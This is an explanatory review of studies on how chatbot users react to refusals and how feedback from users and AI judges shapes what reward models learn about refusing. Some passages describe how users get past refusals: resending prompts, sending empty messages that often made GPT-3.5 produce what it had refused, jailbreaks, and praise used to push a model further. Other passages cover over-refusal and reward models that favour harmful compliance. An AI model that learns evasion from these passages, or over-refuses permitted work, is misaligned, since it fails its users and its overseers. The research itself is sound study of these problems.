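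The demand is large, though the average would be lower if the researchers had kept the unpopular chatbots. The site also counts conversations, not people. Creators on FlowGPT choose from a range of language models and can write instructions that get around a model's limits. A company with strict rules can therefore end up serving permissiveness-seeking users who never chose its model, through a chatbot that someone else built on it.

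### From votes to market shares

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate where people would go based on their preferences, rather than observing where they went. Their data are users' votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They fitted a discrete-choice model, a statistical tool that economists use to infer what people value from the options they pick.

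They found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often. Weaker open models could therefore compete for risky prompts by answering them. The authors conclude that forcing every company to adopt the same moderation policy could make the market more concentrated and benefit the proprietary models.

A much simplified version of such a model shows where the last result comes from. Let a chatbot's value to a user with a risky prompt be

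v = q − ρd

where q is the quality of its answers, ρ is the share of risky prompts it refuses, and d is how much a refusal costs the user. Researchers sort the prompts into safe and risky, mark which replies were refusals, and search for the values of q and d that make the observed votes most likely. Chatbot j's predicted share of the risky prompts is then

share of j = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_n))

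With only two chatbots, this is the same formula that reward models use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model has a quality of 2 and refuses half of all risky prompts, an open model has a quality of 1 and refuses a tenth, and d is 3. On safe prompts, which neither refuses, the closed model gets 73 percent of users. On risky prompts, its value falls to 0.5 and the open model's to 0.7, so the closed model's share drops to 45 percent. If a regulator made both models refuse half of the risky prompts, refusals would lower their values by the same amount, and the closed model's share would return to 73 percent.

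The market shares in this kind of statistical model are predictions. LMArena's voters see anonymous models, so a vote against a refusal doesn't mean that the voter has switched chatbots. To switch in ordinary life, a user would have to know that another chatbot would answer and think it worth the price and trouble. The study is good evidence that refusals make a model less attractive for risky prompts and so give people a reason to move to chatbots that refuse less, but it can't show how many do.

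### Arriving, asking for more or leaving

A permissive chatbot could end up with a high share of borderline requests in three ways. New users may come because they have heard that it answers such requests. Existing users may make more of them once they learn what it will do. Or strict services may drive away people who make borderline requests, who then move to whichever lenient service is most convenient. The first and third are self-selection, but the second is not, because the same people are still using the chatbot.

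There is some evidence both that users arrive at permissive chatbots and that they leave after refusals. Links to WildChat circulated on Reddit, a likely way for new users to find it, although the posts may have advertised free GPT-4 more than lax rules. Kireyev found that refusals made users less likely to send another message in 7 of the 13 combinations of model and log that could be measured precisely. This finding is about leaving a conversation, and the users may well have returned to the same chatbot the next day.

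Existing users may ask for more sexual content partly because the chatbot introduces it. Li, Han and colleagues found that some FlowGPT chatbots produced explicit material for users who had not written an erotic prompt. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* likewise reports that a small group of Character.AI users on Reddit described surprise or annoyance at how readily the characters turned a conversation sexual. Logs from such a service would contain a lot of sexual role-play even if no users had joined looking for it.

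The three explanations look the same in a single month's log. In the short run, the difference may not matter much to a developer, since a thumbs-down on a refusal counts the same whether it comes from a new user or an old one. Over several rounds of retraining, it could matter a great deal, because a fixed group of users will make a limited number of requests for erotica, while a chatbot with a growing reputation for leniency can keep drawing in new people.

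Telling the explanations apart requires a change in the model and records of which accounts were active before and after it. If a chatbot becomes more lenient, extra requests from new accounts mean that users are arriving, while extra requests from old accounts mean that existing users are asking for more. If it becomes stricter, researchers could check whether users who used to ask for erotica stop using the chatbot or use it for something else.

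WildChat contains one such change. On June 27, 2023, OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-3.5, which accounts for 25 percent of the log's conversations, with a June version, which accounts for 46 percent. After the update, the chatbots' rate of flagged messages fell from above the users' rate to below it, and it kept falling over the following months.

Many people seem to have kept asking for explicit material after the model became less willing to provide it. The users' rate and the chatbots' rate changed places, so the users' rate must have fallen less, if it fell at all. If the stricter model had quickly driven away the people who wanted such material, the users' rate should have fallen about as steeply as the chatbots' rate.

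This is a weak test, though. A user who rephrases a refused request three times adds three flagged user messages and no flagged chatbot messages, so the users' rate could hold steady even if fewer people were asking. A few heavy users could have the same effect. The GPT-4 service could have been a comparison, but it was offline in the months after the update. Some of its users may have moved to GPT-3.5 when the new version arrived, which would have changed the mix of requests for reasons unrelated to refusals. Because the update made the model stricter, it also cannot show whether a more lenient model would have attracted anyone.

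The released data would support a better test. Zhao and colleagues replaced each internet address with a code that stays the same across conversations, and recorded browser details. A researcher could list the codes linked to sexual requests in May 2023, then check how many were still active in August and what their users were requesting by then. Some people's addresses will have changed over the summer, so the count would overstate how many people had left.

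## How do users respond when a chatbot refuses?

People mark refusals down heavily when they vote on or rate replies, but their behavior in the conversation varies more. Some leave after a refusal, many ask again, and in one large group of WildChat conversations refusals may even have led to more messages. So a refusal can look like a good or bad reply depending on which signal the developer learns from.

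### Votes between two replies

Voters in Chatbot Arena can pick the better of two replies or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with only one prompt. He sorted 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier matched his labels on 88 percent of the replies he had held back for testing. Replies that raised a concern but still attempted the task went into separate categories, called disclaimers.

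The votes came out as follows, in percent:

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38 | 34 | 28 |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 46 | 39 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 51 | 41 |

Because of the ties, normal answers won only 36 percent of their votes, so the 8 percent for ethical refusals is closer to normal than it looks. Excluding ties, normal answers won 52 percent of their votes, technical refusals 26 percent and ethical refusals 14 percent.

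Ties were probably common for refusals because both models often refused the same prompt, leaving voters little to choose between. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won 4 percent of the votes and technical refusals won 13 percent. These figures are more useful for judging feedback pressure, because a developer who trains only on decided votes would discard many comparisons between two refusals and keep those in which a refusal lost to an answer.

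Models that refuse a lot might also write worse answers, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, what kind of reply the opponent gave, and the length of both replies. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

Pasch suggests that users resent ethical refusals more because they feel judged, and Li and colleagues observe that an appeal to ethics shifts the blame for the refusal onto the user. But the quality of the competing reply may matter more. If one model can't provide today's gold price, its rival's answer is probably out of date or invented, whereas if one declines to write a dirty joke, its rival may well have written one. Resentment also looks less likely to be the main cause because answers with an ethical disclaimer still won 27 percent of votes against normal answers. Voters seem to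 have minded what was missing from refusals far more than the moral remark.

### Longer refusals and flagged prompts

Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. The same increase in similarity to the user's prompt, as measured by a language model, was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Length made no clear difference to the win rate of technical refusals. A longer ethical refusal may contain an explanation, an alternative or some of the information the user wanted. We can't tell from Pasch's data which of these won the votes, so it is unclear how much a developer could gain by rewording refusals.

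Pasch also found that voters were more forgiving of ethical refusals when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt, as it had for 796 of the 2,655. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11 percent of their votes and lost 43 percent, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7 percent and lost 55 percent.

He concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't account for the reply each refusal was judged against. Models are presumably more likely to refuse flagged prompts, so more refusals of those prompts would have been judged against another refusal and avoided a loss. The tie rates fit this explanation, at 45 percent for flagged prompts and 38 percent for the rest.

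Pasch predicted that voters would punish refusals most on less sensitive subjects, such as fictional role-play, political satire and edgy humor, but his test did not measure any of these. He mentions that the unflagged prompts included lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games, but he reports no separate win rates for them. Explicit role-play would mostly be among the flagged prompts.

Only 42 of the flagged prompts were sexual. Refusals of these won 5 percent of their votes, or about two, and lost 57 percent. The same rates appear in the row for 234 violent prompts, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. If the sexual figures are right, voters disliked these refusals more than most, but 42 votes are too few to rely on.

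### When users know that their request is harmful

Arena votes don't record why users made their requests. To test whether motive matters, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, assigned motives to 480 people in the United States. (A different Zheng compiled the LMSYS log.) Each participant put eight innocuous-looking questions to chatbots and rated the replies, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. A participant who asked for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or looking for jokes to turn against certain groups. For some participants, the chatbots refused the malicious requests and answered the benign ones. For the others, they did the reverse.

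The refusals came in four styles. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection offered help with something related. In partial compliance, the chatbot gave general information without usable detail and did not say that it was withholding anything.

On a seven-point scale, satisfaction averaged about 5.5 for a full answer. It was 3.5 points lower for a direct refusal, 2.7 points lower for an explanation or a redirection, and 1.4 points lower for partial compliance. Participants' willingness to use the chatbot again followed the same pattern, falling 3.0 points for a direct refusal and 1.2 for partial compliance.

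The assigned motive mattered far less than the style of reply. Participants also rated how ethically appropriate each reply was. Style accounted for 22 percent of the variation in those ratings, and motive accounted for 0.04 percent. Even participants assigned a harmful motive thought better of a chatbot that helped them.

A justified refusal seems to have lowered satisfaction less than an over-refusal did, though still substantially. Compared with a full answer to someone with the same motive, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.0 points out of seven for participants with malicious motives and by 3.9 for those with benign ones. These figures come from adding up all the terms in the statistical model that Zheng and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but this is probably wrong for direct refusals because it rests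 on only some of the terms that depend on motive.

The experiment may understate how much motive matters. The questions looked harmless, so a refusal to share classic jokes could have seemed absurd whatever motive the participant was assigned. The participants also had no real stake in the answers, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in character. None of the questions asked for sexual content, and someone who really wants an explicit scene might react more strongly to a refusal, or might expect it and not mind.

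### One bad reply or a bad chatbot

A user who gives one reply a low rating may not have a low opinion of the chatbot. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people in the United States, who each rated a mix of correct and false answers to 18 factual questions. The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. In some groups it explained its refusals by saying that it had too little information or that its information conflicted.

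Participants rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, yet they were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Explaining the refusals raised average satisfaction on a five-point scale from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals and from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, though the smaller increase could easily be chance.

After the 18 questions, participants rated the chatbot as a whole for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings did not differ clearly between the groups, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher.

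All of these were technical refusals, and the questions avoided polarizing subjects, so the experiment offers little evidence about how users respond to a chatbot that declines on moral grounds. It does show that people can dislike every refusal they get without thinking much less of the product. In this experiment, a developer who trained on ratings of single replies would see strong opposition to refusals that would hardly show up in a survey of users at the end.

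### Asking again

Users outside an experiment can also complain, try again or leave. Gao, Chen and colleagues studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and Reddit discussions about them in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025). The policies usually gave few details about how to appeal a moderation decision. Users were often frustrated by moderation mistakes and by the support they got afterwards. For someone who thinks a refusal is wrong, trying again may be the most practical way to contest it.

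In WildChat, Deshmukh and colleagues found that after the chatbot refused a sensitive prompt, 17 percent of users' next prompts were essentially the same text, sent within two hours, compared with 8 percent after other replies. For the average user, about 36 percent of these repeats avoided a refusal. Repeating a prompt in a new conversation worked 28 percent of the time, about four times as often as repeating it in the same conversation, among users who tried both.

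In 83 percent of the groups of related prompts that contained a jailbreak, the opening prompt already included one, so jailbreaks were usually not a reaction to a refusal.

### The same prompt, refused and answered

It is hard to tell from chat logs whether a refusal makes users stop sending messages. Users who are refused tend to have made riskier requests, and people who make such requests may send fewer messages whatever the reply. Kireyev designed RAW (Refusal Aversion in the Wild) to separate the effect of the refusal from that of the request. The method relies on chatbots generating replies partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another.

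1. Kireyev took 354,127 English conversations from the LMSYS log and the later WildChat release, and grouped them by model and by the sample they came from.
2. A language model labeled the chatbot's first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not.
3. Kireyev recorded re-engagement, meaning whether the user sent another message after that reply.
4. He kept only conversations whose first prompt had a risk score above 0.01 from OpenAI's moderation tool. This is a low bar, and a medical exam question about the facial nerve cleared it.
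5. He then compared re-engagement after refusals with re-engagement after answers to very similar prompts.

For example, ten conversations with the same version of GPT-4 Turbo contain the same request, word for word, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once, so the wording of the request can't explain the difference.

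Few prompts have so many exact copies, so the main estimate also uses statistical predictions based on the content of each prompt:

effect = [sum over refused (Y − m) − sum over answered w(Y − m)] / N

w = p / (1 − p)

Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 if not. The predicted chance of another message if the chatbot had answered is m, the predicted chance of a refusal is p, and N is the number of refused conversations. The first sum measures how much less often refused users sent another message than predicted. The second compares the prediction with what users who got an answer did, and gives the most weight to prompts that the model was likely to refuse.

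In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the prediction m was 0.29 and the user left, so that conversation contributes −0.29. The user who got the episode also left, despite a prediction of 0.37. This suggests that the predictions were too high for such prompts, so the second sum adds back about 0.37. Over all 36,410 conversations with this version of GPT-4 Turbo, the estimated effect of a refusal was −13.4 percentage points.

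In conversations with Koala, an early open model, re-engagement was 21 points lower after refusals than after answers. The gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for the content of the prompts.

He judged 13 combinations of model and sample precise enough to report as his main results. The "risky" WildChat samples contain only prompts above the risk threshold, while the "general" ones began as ordinary traffic.

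| Model | Sample | Change in re-engagement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
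| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13B, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals clearly reduced re-engagement in the first seven rows. Results in the other six vary. For GPT-4.1 mini, the interval is so narrow that any effect must have been tiny. For GPT-4o mini on the risky sample, the data are consistent with a loss of 11 points or no loss.

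### How far to trust the estimates

The main weakness is that two similar prompts may differ in some way that Kireyev's measures miss. A jailbreak, for instance, might change both the chance of a refusal and the user's determination to continue. He calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal, but a weaker factor could overturn the others. Another problem is that users in the LMSYS log could adjust how random the model's replies were, and the log didn't record their settings.

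The refusal labels are another source of error. When Kireyev used a different model to identify refusals, the loss for Vicuna-13B shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the other six clear losses remained. He also grouped ethical refusals with technical ones and did not separate justified refusals from excessive ones.

The method works worst on the strictest models. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68 percent of the risky prompts, which left too few answers for a precise comparison, so Kireyev excluded it from the main results. All the conversations were in English, both sites attract enthusiasts and testers, and the newest model dates from April 2025. Kireyev warns against assuming that the effects would be the same size in consumer products.

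Re-engagement within one conversation is also an imperfect measure of leaving, because a user who pastes the same request into a new conversation counts as having left the old one. In one of Kireyev's own examples, two almost identical prompts came from the same internet address within a month, and the user abandoned the refused conversation and continued the other. Since repeated requests in WildChat worked better in a new conversation, some of the measured losses may be people who were still using the chatbot.

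### Different users, different reactions

The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model on the same website over roughly the same months. A refusal reduced re-engagement by 7.6 points in the general sample and 2.9 in the risky one. Kireyev concludes that the size of the reduction depends partly on who is using the model.

The comparison doesn't establish that people who make risky requests mind refusals less. Kireyev applied the same risk threshold to both samples, and the typical prompt left in the general sample had the higher risk score, 0.18 compared with 0.14. If the samples are independent, the difference between the two estimates could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 10 points. Neither sample identifies permissiveness-seeking users, so their reaction could be stronger or weaker than either estimate.

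The GPT-3.5 sample is the only one in which refusals may have increased re-engagement substantially. It covers the stricter June 2023 version of the model, with 29,936 conversations from 10,130 IP addresses. The estimated increase is 8.2 points, which is statistically clear only if every conversation is treated as coming from a different person. Repeat users supplied 76 percent of the conversations, and when Kireyev accounts for this, the confidence interval includes zero. When he compares only conversations from different addresses, the increase falls to 1.9 points, which could also be chance. The extra messages therefore seem to have come largely from persistent individuals.

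Kireyev used a language model to classify the messages that followed refusals. In the GPT-3.5 sample, 78 percent of the non-empty messages repeated the request or escalated it, for example with a jailbreak. He cites this as evidence of persistence, but the share was also 78 percent across all 13 combinations, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 was different.

The empty messages can probably be counted as attempts to get what the model had refused. In the GPT-3.5 sample, 41 percent of the messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5 percent in any other sample. An empty message made the model reply again, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, the model often produced what it had just refused. Such attempts made up about 87 percent of the messages after a refusal if they include all the empty ones.

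Consistent with this, the estimated increase was 14.3 points for short refusals and about zero for long ones, although both figures are imprecise. GPT-3.5's typical refusal was a stock phrase of about 62 characters, which a user could quickly dismiss.

### When votes and message counts disagree

These users wanted an answer and would probably have voted against the refusals, but a developer who measured success by the number of messages would have counted the refusals as successes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of every 100 users write again after an answer and 38 of every 100 write again after a refusal. A reward for re-engagement would then favor refusing, even if the eight extra users wrote only to get around the refusal. Among users like those in the general GPT-4o sample, the same reward would favor answering.

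Votes and message counts often agree, but they can push in different directions or with very different force, even if every user dislikes being refused. GPT-4.1 mini's users were about as likely to continue after a refusal as after an answer, so message counts would put only weak pressure against refusals on a model like it. Arena-style votes could still put strong pressure on the same model.

The content of a user's next message is more informative than whether they send one. After a refusal, 8 percent of non-empty messages were complaints and 20 percent were jailbreaks or other escalation, compared with 1 percent and 6.5 percent after an answer. A developer who treats complaints and escalation as dissatisfaction would count many of these replies against the refusal, like downvotes. Repeated requests are harder to interpret, because people also repeat or refine a request after getting an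 answer, usually to get a better one.

A company that sells subscriptions may care more about whether users come back next month. RAW doesn't measure that, and participants in Nahar and colleagues' study used the chatbot for only one session.

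## What does a reward model learn about refusals from user feedback?

A reward model can learn to score refusals below answers even when the request is plainly harmful. The clearest evidence comes from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reward model trained on the messages WildChat users sent after each reply. When the team left the labels from complaints about justified refusals uncorrected, the model scored a refusal above a harmful answer only 28.5 percent of the time. Correcting about 572 labels raised this to 90.4 percent but also made the model much worse at recognizing over-refusals.

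### From follow-up messages to labels

WildChat contains no ratings, so Peng and colleagues inferred users' satisfaction with a reply from the message that followed it. They began with 10,000 cases, each consisting of a request, a reply and a follow-up message, and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, classify the follow-ups. About 82 percent expressed no opinion of the reply, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. The researchers read 200 of the cases and found that most of the neutral messages were new requests.

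Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on how feedback is defined. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues told their labeling model to look for explicit evidence. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 to label WildChat messages and classified 4.4 percent as dissatisfied and 1.3 percent as satisfied. All three teams found much more criticism than praise.

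The strict definition probably misses most of what users do after a refusal. In Kireyev's data, people who wrote again mostly repeated or escalated the request and seldom complained. A user who resends the same request has expressed no explicit opinion.

For the full dataset, Peng and colleagues sorted user messages from English and Chinese conversations into five classes: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They relabeled a neutral message as positive if the user had clearly approved of a reply within two turns on the same topic, which added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29 percent. They then corrected the labels on complaints about justified refusals and dropped the remaining neutral cases, leaving about 186,000 labeled replies.

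These figures imply roughly 55,000 positive labels and 131,000 negative ones. At the first sample's ratio of 17 negatives for every positive, there would be only about 8,000 positives. The extra class for positive engagement explains some of the difference. The labeling instructions may explain more, because they allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the reply itself when the user's message was unclear. It could then mark a high-quality reply as positive engagement and a misleading, wrong or unsafe one as a rejection. Some of this "user feedback" is therefore an AI model's opinion, and an explicit scene that the user continued without comment could have received the lowest label.

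### A score from one to four

Most reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. WildReward's labels rate one reply at a time, from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues trained the model on these labels with ordinal regression, which uses the order of the labels without assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

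For each reply, the model estimates the answers to three yes-or-no questions: is the label above 1, above 2, and above 3? Training penalizes it for giving the correct answers a low probability. The reply's score is then

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

The score is the model's prediction of the average label. In an invented example, the three probabilities are 40, 10 and 0 percent for a refusal and 90, 60 and 10 percent for an explicit scene. The refusal scores 1.5 and the scene 2.6, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to write the scene.

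With this method, a refusal can get a low score without ever being ranked below an answer, if refusals in the training data usually have low labels. Dropping the neutral cases makes this likely. For example, if 100 users receive a refusal and 70 change the subject, 29 complain and one says thank you, the dataset keeps 30 labels, 29 of them negative, although most of the users never objected.

Developers can handle silence in other ways. When Meta trained its reward model for heart reactions, it counted silence against the reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) instead treats silence as missing information and tries to correct for the effect of users' opinions on whether they react. However, the simulated users in that study reacted to every good reply and only half of the bad ones. WildChat users seem more likely to react to bad replies, so the simulation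 is weak evidence of how well the method would work on complaints about refusals.

### What 572 corrections changed

To find unjustified complaints, gpt-oss-120b checked whether each reply with a negative label was a refusal and whether the request was harmful or sensitive. The instructions listed illegal acts, violence, self-harm, sexual content, private information and hate speech as examples of such requests. If the chatbot had refused a harmful or sensitive request, the refusal counted as correct and the complaint as an error. Complaints about refusals of harmless requests stayed in the data.

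These rules treat refusing to write adult erotica much like refusing to give bomb instructions. They also list creative writing as an example of a safe request, so an erotic story fits both categories and the labeling model had to assign it to one. The corrections therefore depend on how one model interpreted a short policy, and a company with a "grown-up mode" would want different corrections.

Peng and colleagues then trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter reward model, one with the corrections and one without. They tested both on reply pairs from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). A reward model passes an item if it scores the better reply higher. For 284 plainly harmful prompts, such as how to make a bomb, the better reply is a refusal. For 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the better reply is an answer. The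 comparisons below pair replies of the same style, so that length and formatting don't decide the result.

| Training data | Correct on harmful prompts (%) | Correct on harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the refusal corrections | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without the extra positive labels | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without either | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Without the corrections, the model scored the harmful answer higher on the equivalent of about 203 of the 284 harmful prompts. With them, that fell to 27, but its errors on the harmless prompts rose from about 5 of 157 to 44. Peng and colleagues explain the improvement on harmful prompts as the removal of a bias against refusals. They don't discuss the increase in errors on harmless prompts, which a developer who wanted fewer over-refusals would consider a serious drawback.

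The corrections made the model favor refusals more overall and also made it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The uncorrected model preferred the answer over the refusal on 97 percent of harmless prompts and 71.5 percent of harmful ones, a gap of about 25 points. The corrected model preferred the answer on 72 and 9.6 percent, respectively, a gap of about 62 points.

Accuracy on ordinary chat, mathematics and programming changed by a point or less, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have found the two reward models nearly identical.

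In the table, adding the extra positive labels raised accuracy on harmful prompts from 68.3 to 90.4 percent when the corrections were in place, but lowered it from 39.7 to 28.5 percent when they weren't. More praise for ordinary answers could plausibly lead the reward model to score refusals lower, but it is harder to see why it would lead the model to score them higher. Peng and colleagues give one result per version and no spread across repeated training runs, so chance may account for some of these differences, though it is unlikely to account for the 62-point fall from 90.4 to 28.5 percent.

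GPT-4o wrote the test's refusals for the harmful prompts, while a small uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, so the refusals may have won some comparisons because they were better written. That can't explain the effect of the corrections, because both versions were tested on the same pairs. The test also doesn't focus on erotic role-play or offensive humor, and a reward model could treat those requests in a way its developer didn't intend even if it handles bomb instructions correctly.

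### Why so few labels had such a large effect

The 572 corrections are about 0.3 percent of the dataset. Training went through the data once in batches of 512, so an average batch contained one or two corrections.

The most likely explanation is that the corrections covered a large share of the labeled refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals were less than 1 percent of the WildChat replies they sampled. At that rate, the 186,000 replies would include fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the corrections would cover at least 30 percent of them. Peng and colleagues had also removed replies shorter than ten words, probably including some of GPT-3.5's stock refusals.

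The share of corrected labels was probably much higher among refusals of harmful requests, because the correction step searched the negative labels for these cases and users rarely give refusals positive feedback. Nearly all the labels on these refusals would have been negative before the corrections, and almost none afterwards. The other 99.7 percent of the data contained little that could outweigh this change.

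Refusals also resemble one another more than coding errors do. Code can fail in thousands of ways, but a large proportion of refusals open with an apology and a statement that the model can't help, so a reward model can learn to give that pattern a low score from relatively few examples. WildReward also started from Qwen3, a language model that could presumably already recognize refusals and dangerous requests, so it only needed to learn how to value them.

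Peng and colleagues conclude that reward models have a sensitive boundary between safe and unsafe replies, but they didn't test these explanations. Correcting 100 of the labels, then 200, then 300 would show whether accuracy rises gradually or jumps.

They also don't say what label they gave the corrected refusals. If they changed it from negative to positive, the corrections not only removed unfair complaints but also trained the model as if users had liked being refused. This might help explain why the corrected model scored over-refusals so highly. Removing the 572 cases would have been a milder change and might have preserved more of the 97 percent accuracy on harmless prompts.

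The result also means that a few hundred complaints were enough to bias the model. This can happen even with a large log if nearly all of its labels concern something other than refusals.

A biased reward model does not necessarily produce a chatbot that refuses less. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train a chatbot and tested it on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and writing, but not on refusals. *CleanRM* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from a safety dataset with errors in its labels. Reward models that corrected for the errors led to safer chatbots than one that did not. For one chatbot, the best method raised the score on a safety test from 0.287 to about 0.515.

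### Praise after toxic requests

Users can also weaken refusals by praising a chatbot when it complies. Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled user messages from WildChat and the LMSYS log, taking from each a thousand that led to positive feedback, a thousand that led to negative feedback and a thousand at random. They scored the messages with Perspective API, an automatic detector of toxic language. In both logs, the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request.

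If that is typical, a reward model trained on praise would learn to favor compliance with such requests. It would learn this from a small and unusual group of messages, since praise is rare.

The difference could have other explanations, though. Some LMSYS users praised the chatbot to encourage it to go further, as part of a jailbreak, and a program that collects feedback would record their praise as approval. In WildChat, requests that drew positive feedback were also more than twice as likely as random ones to call for creativity. Fiction contains insults, threats and swearing, so users who praise a chatbot's crime stories could raise the average toxicity without asking for anything it should refuse. Perspective's score also measures how toxic the language is, so a politely worded request for bomb instructions might score very low.

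The labels were also poor. When Liu, Zhang and Choi checked their automatic detector against conversations they had labeled by hand, only 26 percent of the messages it marked as positive were correct. Most messages in the "positive" group may therefore have contained no praise. Random errors would make the measured difference in toxicity smaller than the true one, but if the detector labeled rude jokes or lines of role-play as praise, it could have produced a difference where none existed.

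The same study found no meaningful difference in refusal rates between replies that drew praise, replies that drew complaints and random replies. The researchers conclude that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals. This is probably true of complaints in general, because refusals are rare, but it doesn't show that users tolerate refusals. Refusals make up less than 1 percent of replies in WildChat, so each group of a thousand replies contained fewer than ten, too few to detect even a doubling of the rate. WildReward also shows that complaints about refusals can be a tiny share of all complaints and still determine how a reward model scores refusals.

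### Labels from AI judges

Many developers now have an AI model choose the better of two replies, which is cheaper than asking people. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch took the Arena comparisons from his study of user votes and had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge them. Ethical refusals won 31 percent of the comparisons with GPT-4o and 27 percent with Llama, several times their rate with users. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. Excluding ties, the win rates were as follows, in percent:

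| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52 | 51 | 52 |
| Ethical refusal | 14 | 38 | 32 |
| Technical refusal | 26 | 31 | 27 |

The judges penalized ethical refusals much less than users did, and technical refusals about as much. Pasch also adjusted for the reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and the kind of reply it competed against. After this adjustment, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

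Pasch calls this a moderation bias. He suspects that the judges reward ethical refusals because their developers trained them to favor such replies, though he could not observe that training. An AI judge may instead reward these refusals because, like a paid annotator, it doesn't need the text the user wanted. But that should make it lenient towards technical refusals too, and neither judge was clearly lenient towards those, which makes Pasch's explanation more convincing.

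User feedback and AI judgments therefore err in opposite directions, at least relative to each other, and the errors won't necessarily cancel when a developer combines them. Users' complaints can discourage justified refusals, while a lenient AI judge can reward over-refusals. WildReward seems to have had both problems at different stages, the first from users' complaints and the second, perhaps, from the AI model's corrections. An average over all prompts could look reasonable even if the reward model was wrong about both kinds of refusal.

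The AI judges also preferred ethical refusals to answers in well under half of the decided comparisons, so adding their votes to users' votes would reduce the average pressure against refusing without reversing it. They may well have preferred refusals when the request was dangerous, but Pasch's overall figures don't separate justified refusals from excessive ones.

AI judgments can also enter a pipeline less obviously, when a model rewrites replies that users disliked. Shi and colleagues used each complaint in WildChat to find a bad reply, then had a model write a better one based on a summary of what the user wanted. Because some users wanted explicit content, the researchers also told the model to make the new reply safe. If a user complained about a refused sex scene, the training pair might contrast the original refusal with a milder scene or a more polite refusal, so the user would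 have influenced how the chatbot refused without getting it to comply.

### Whose complaints were they?

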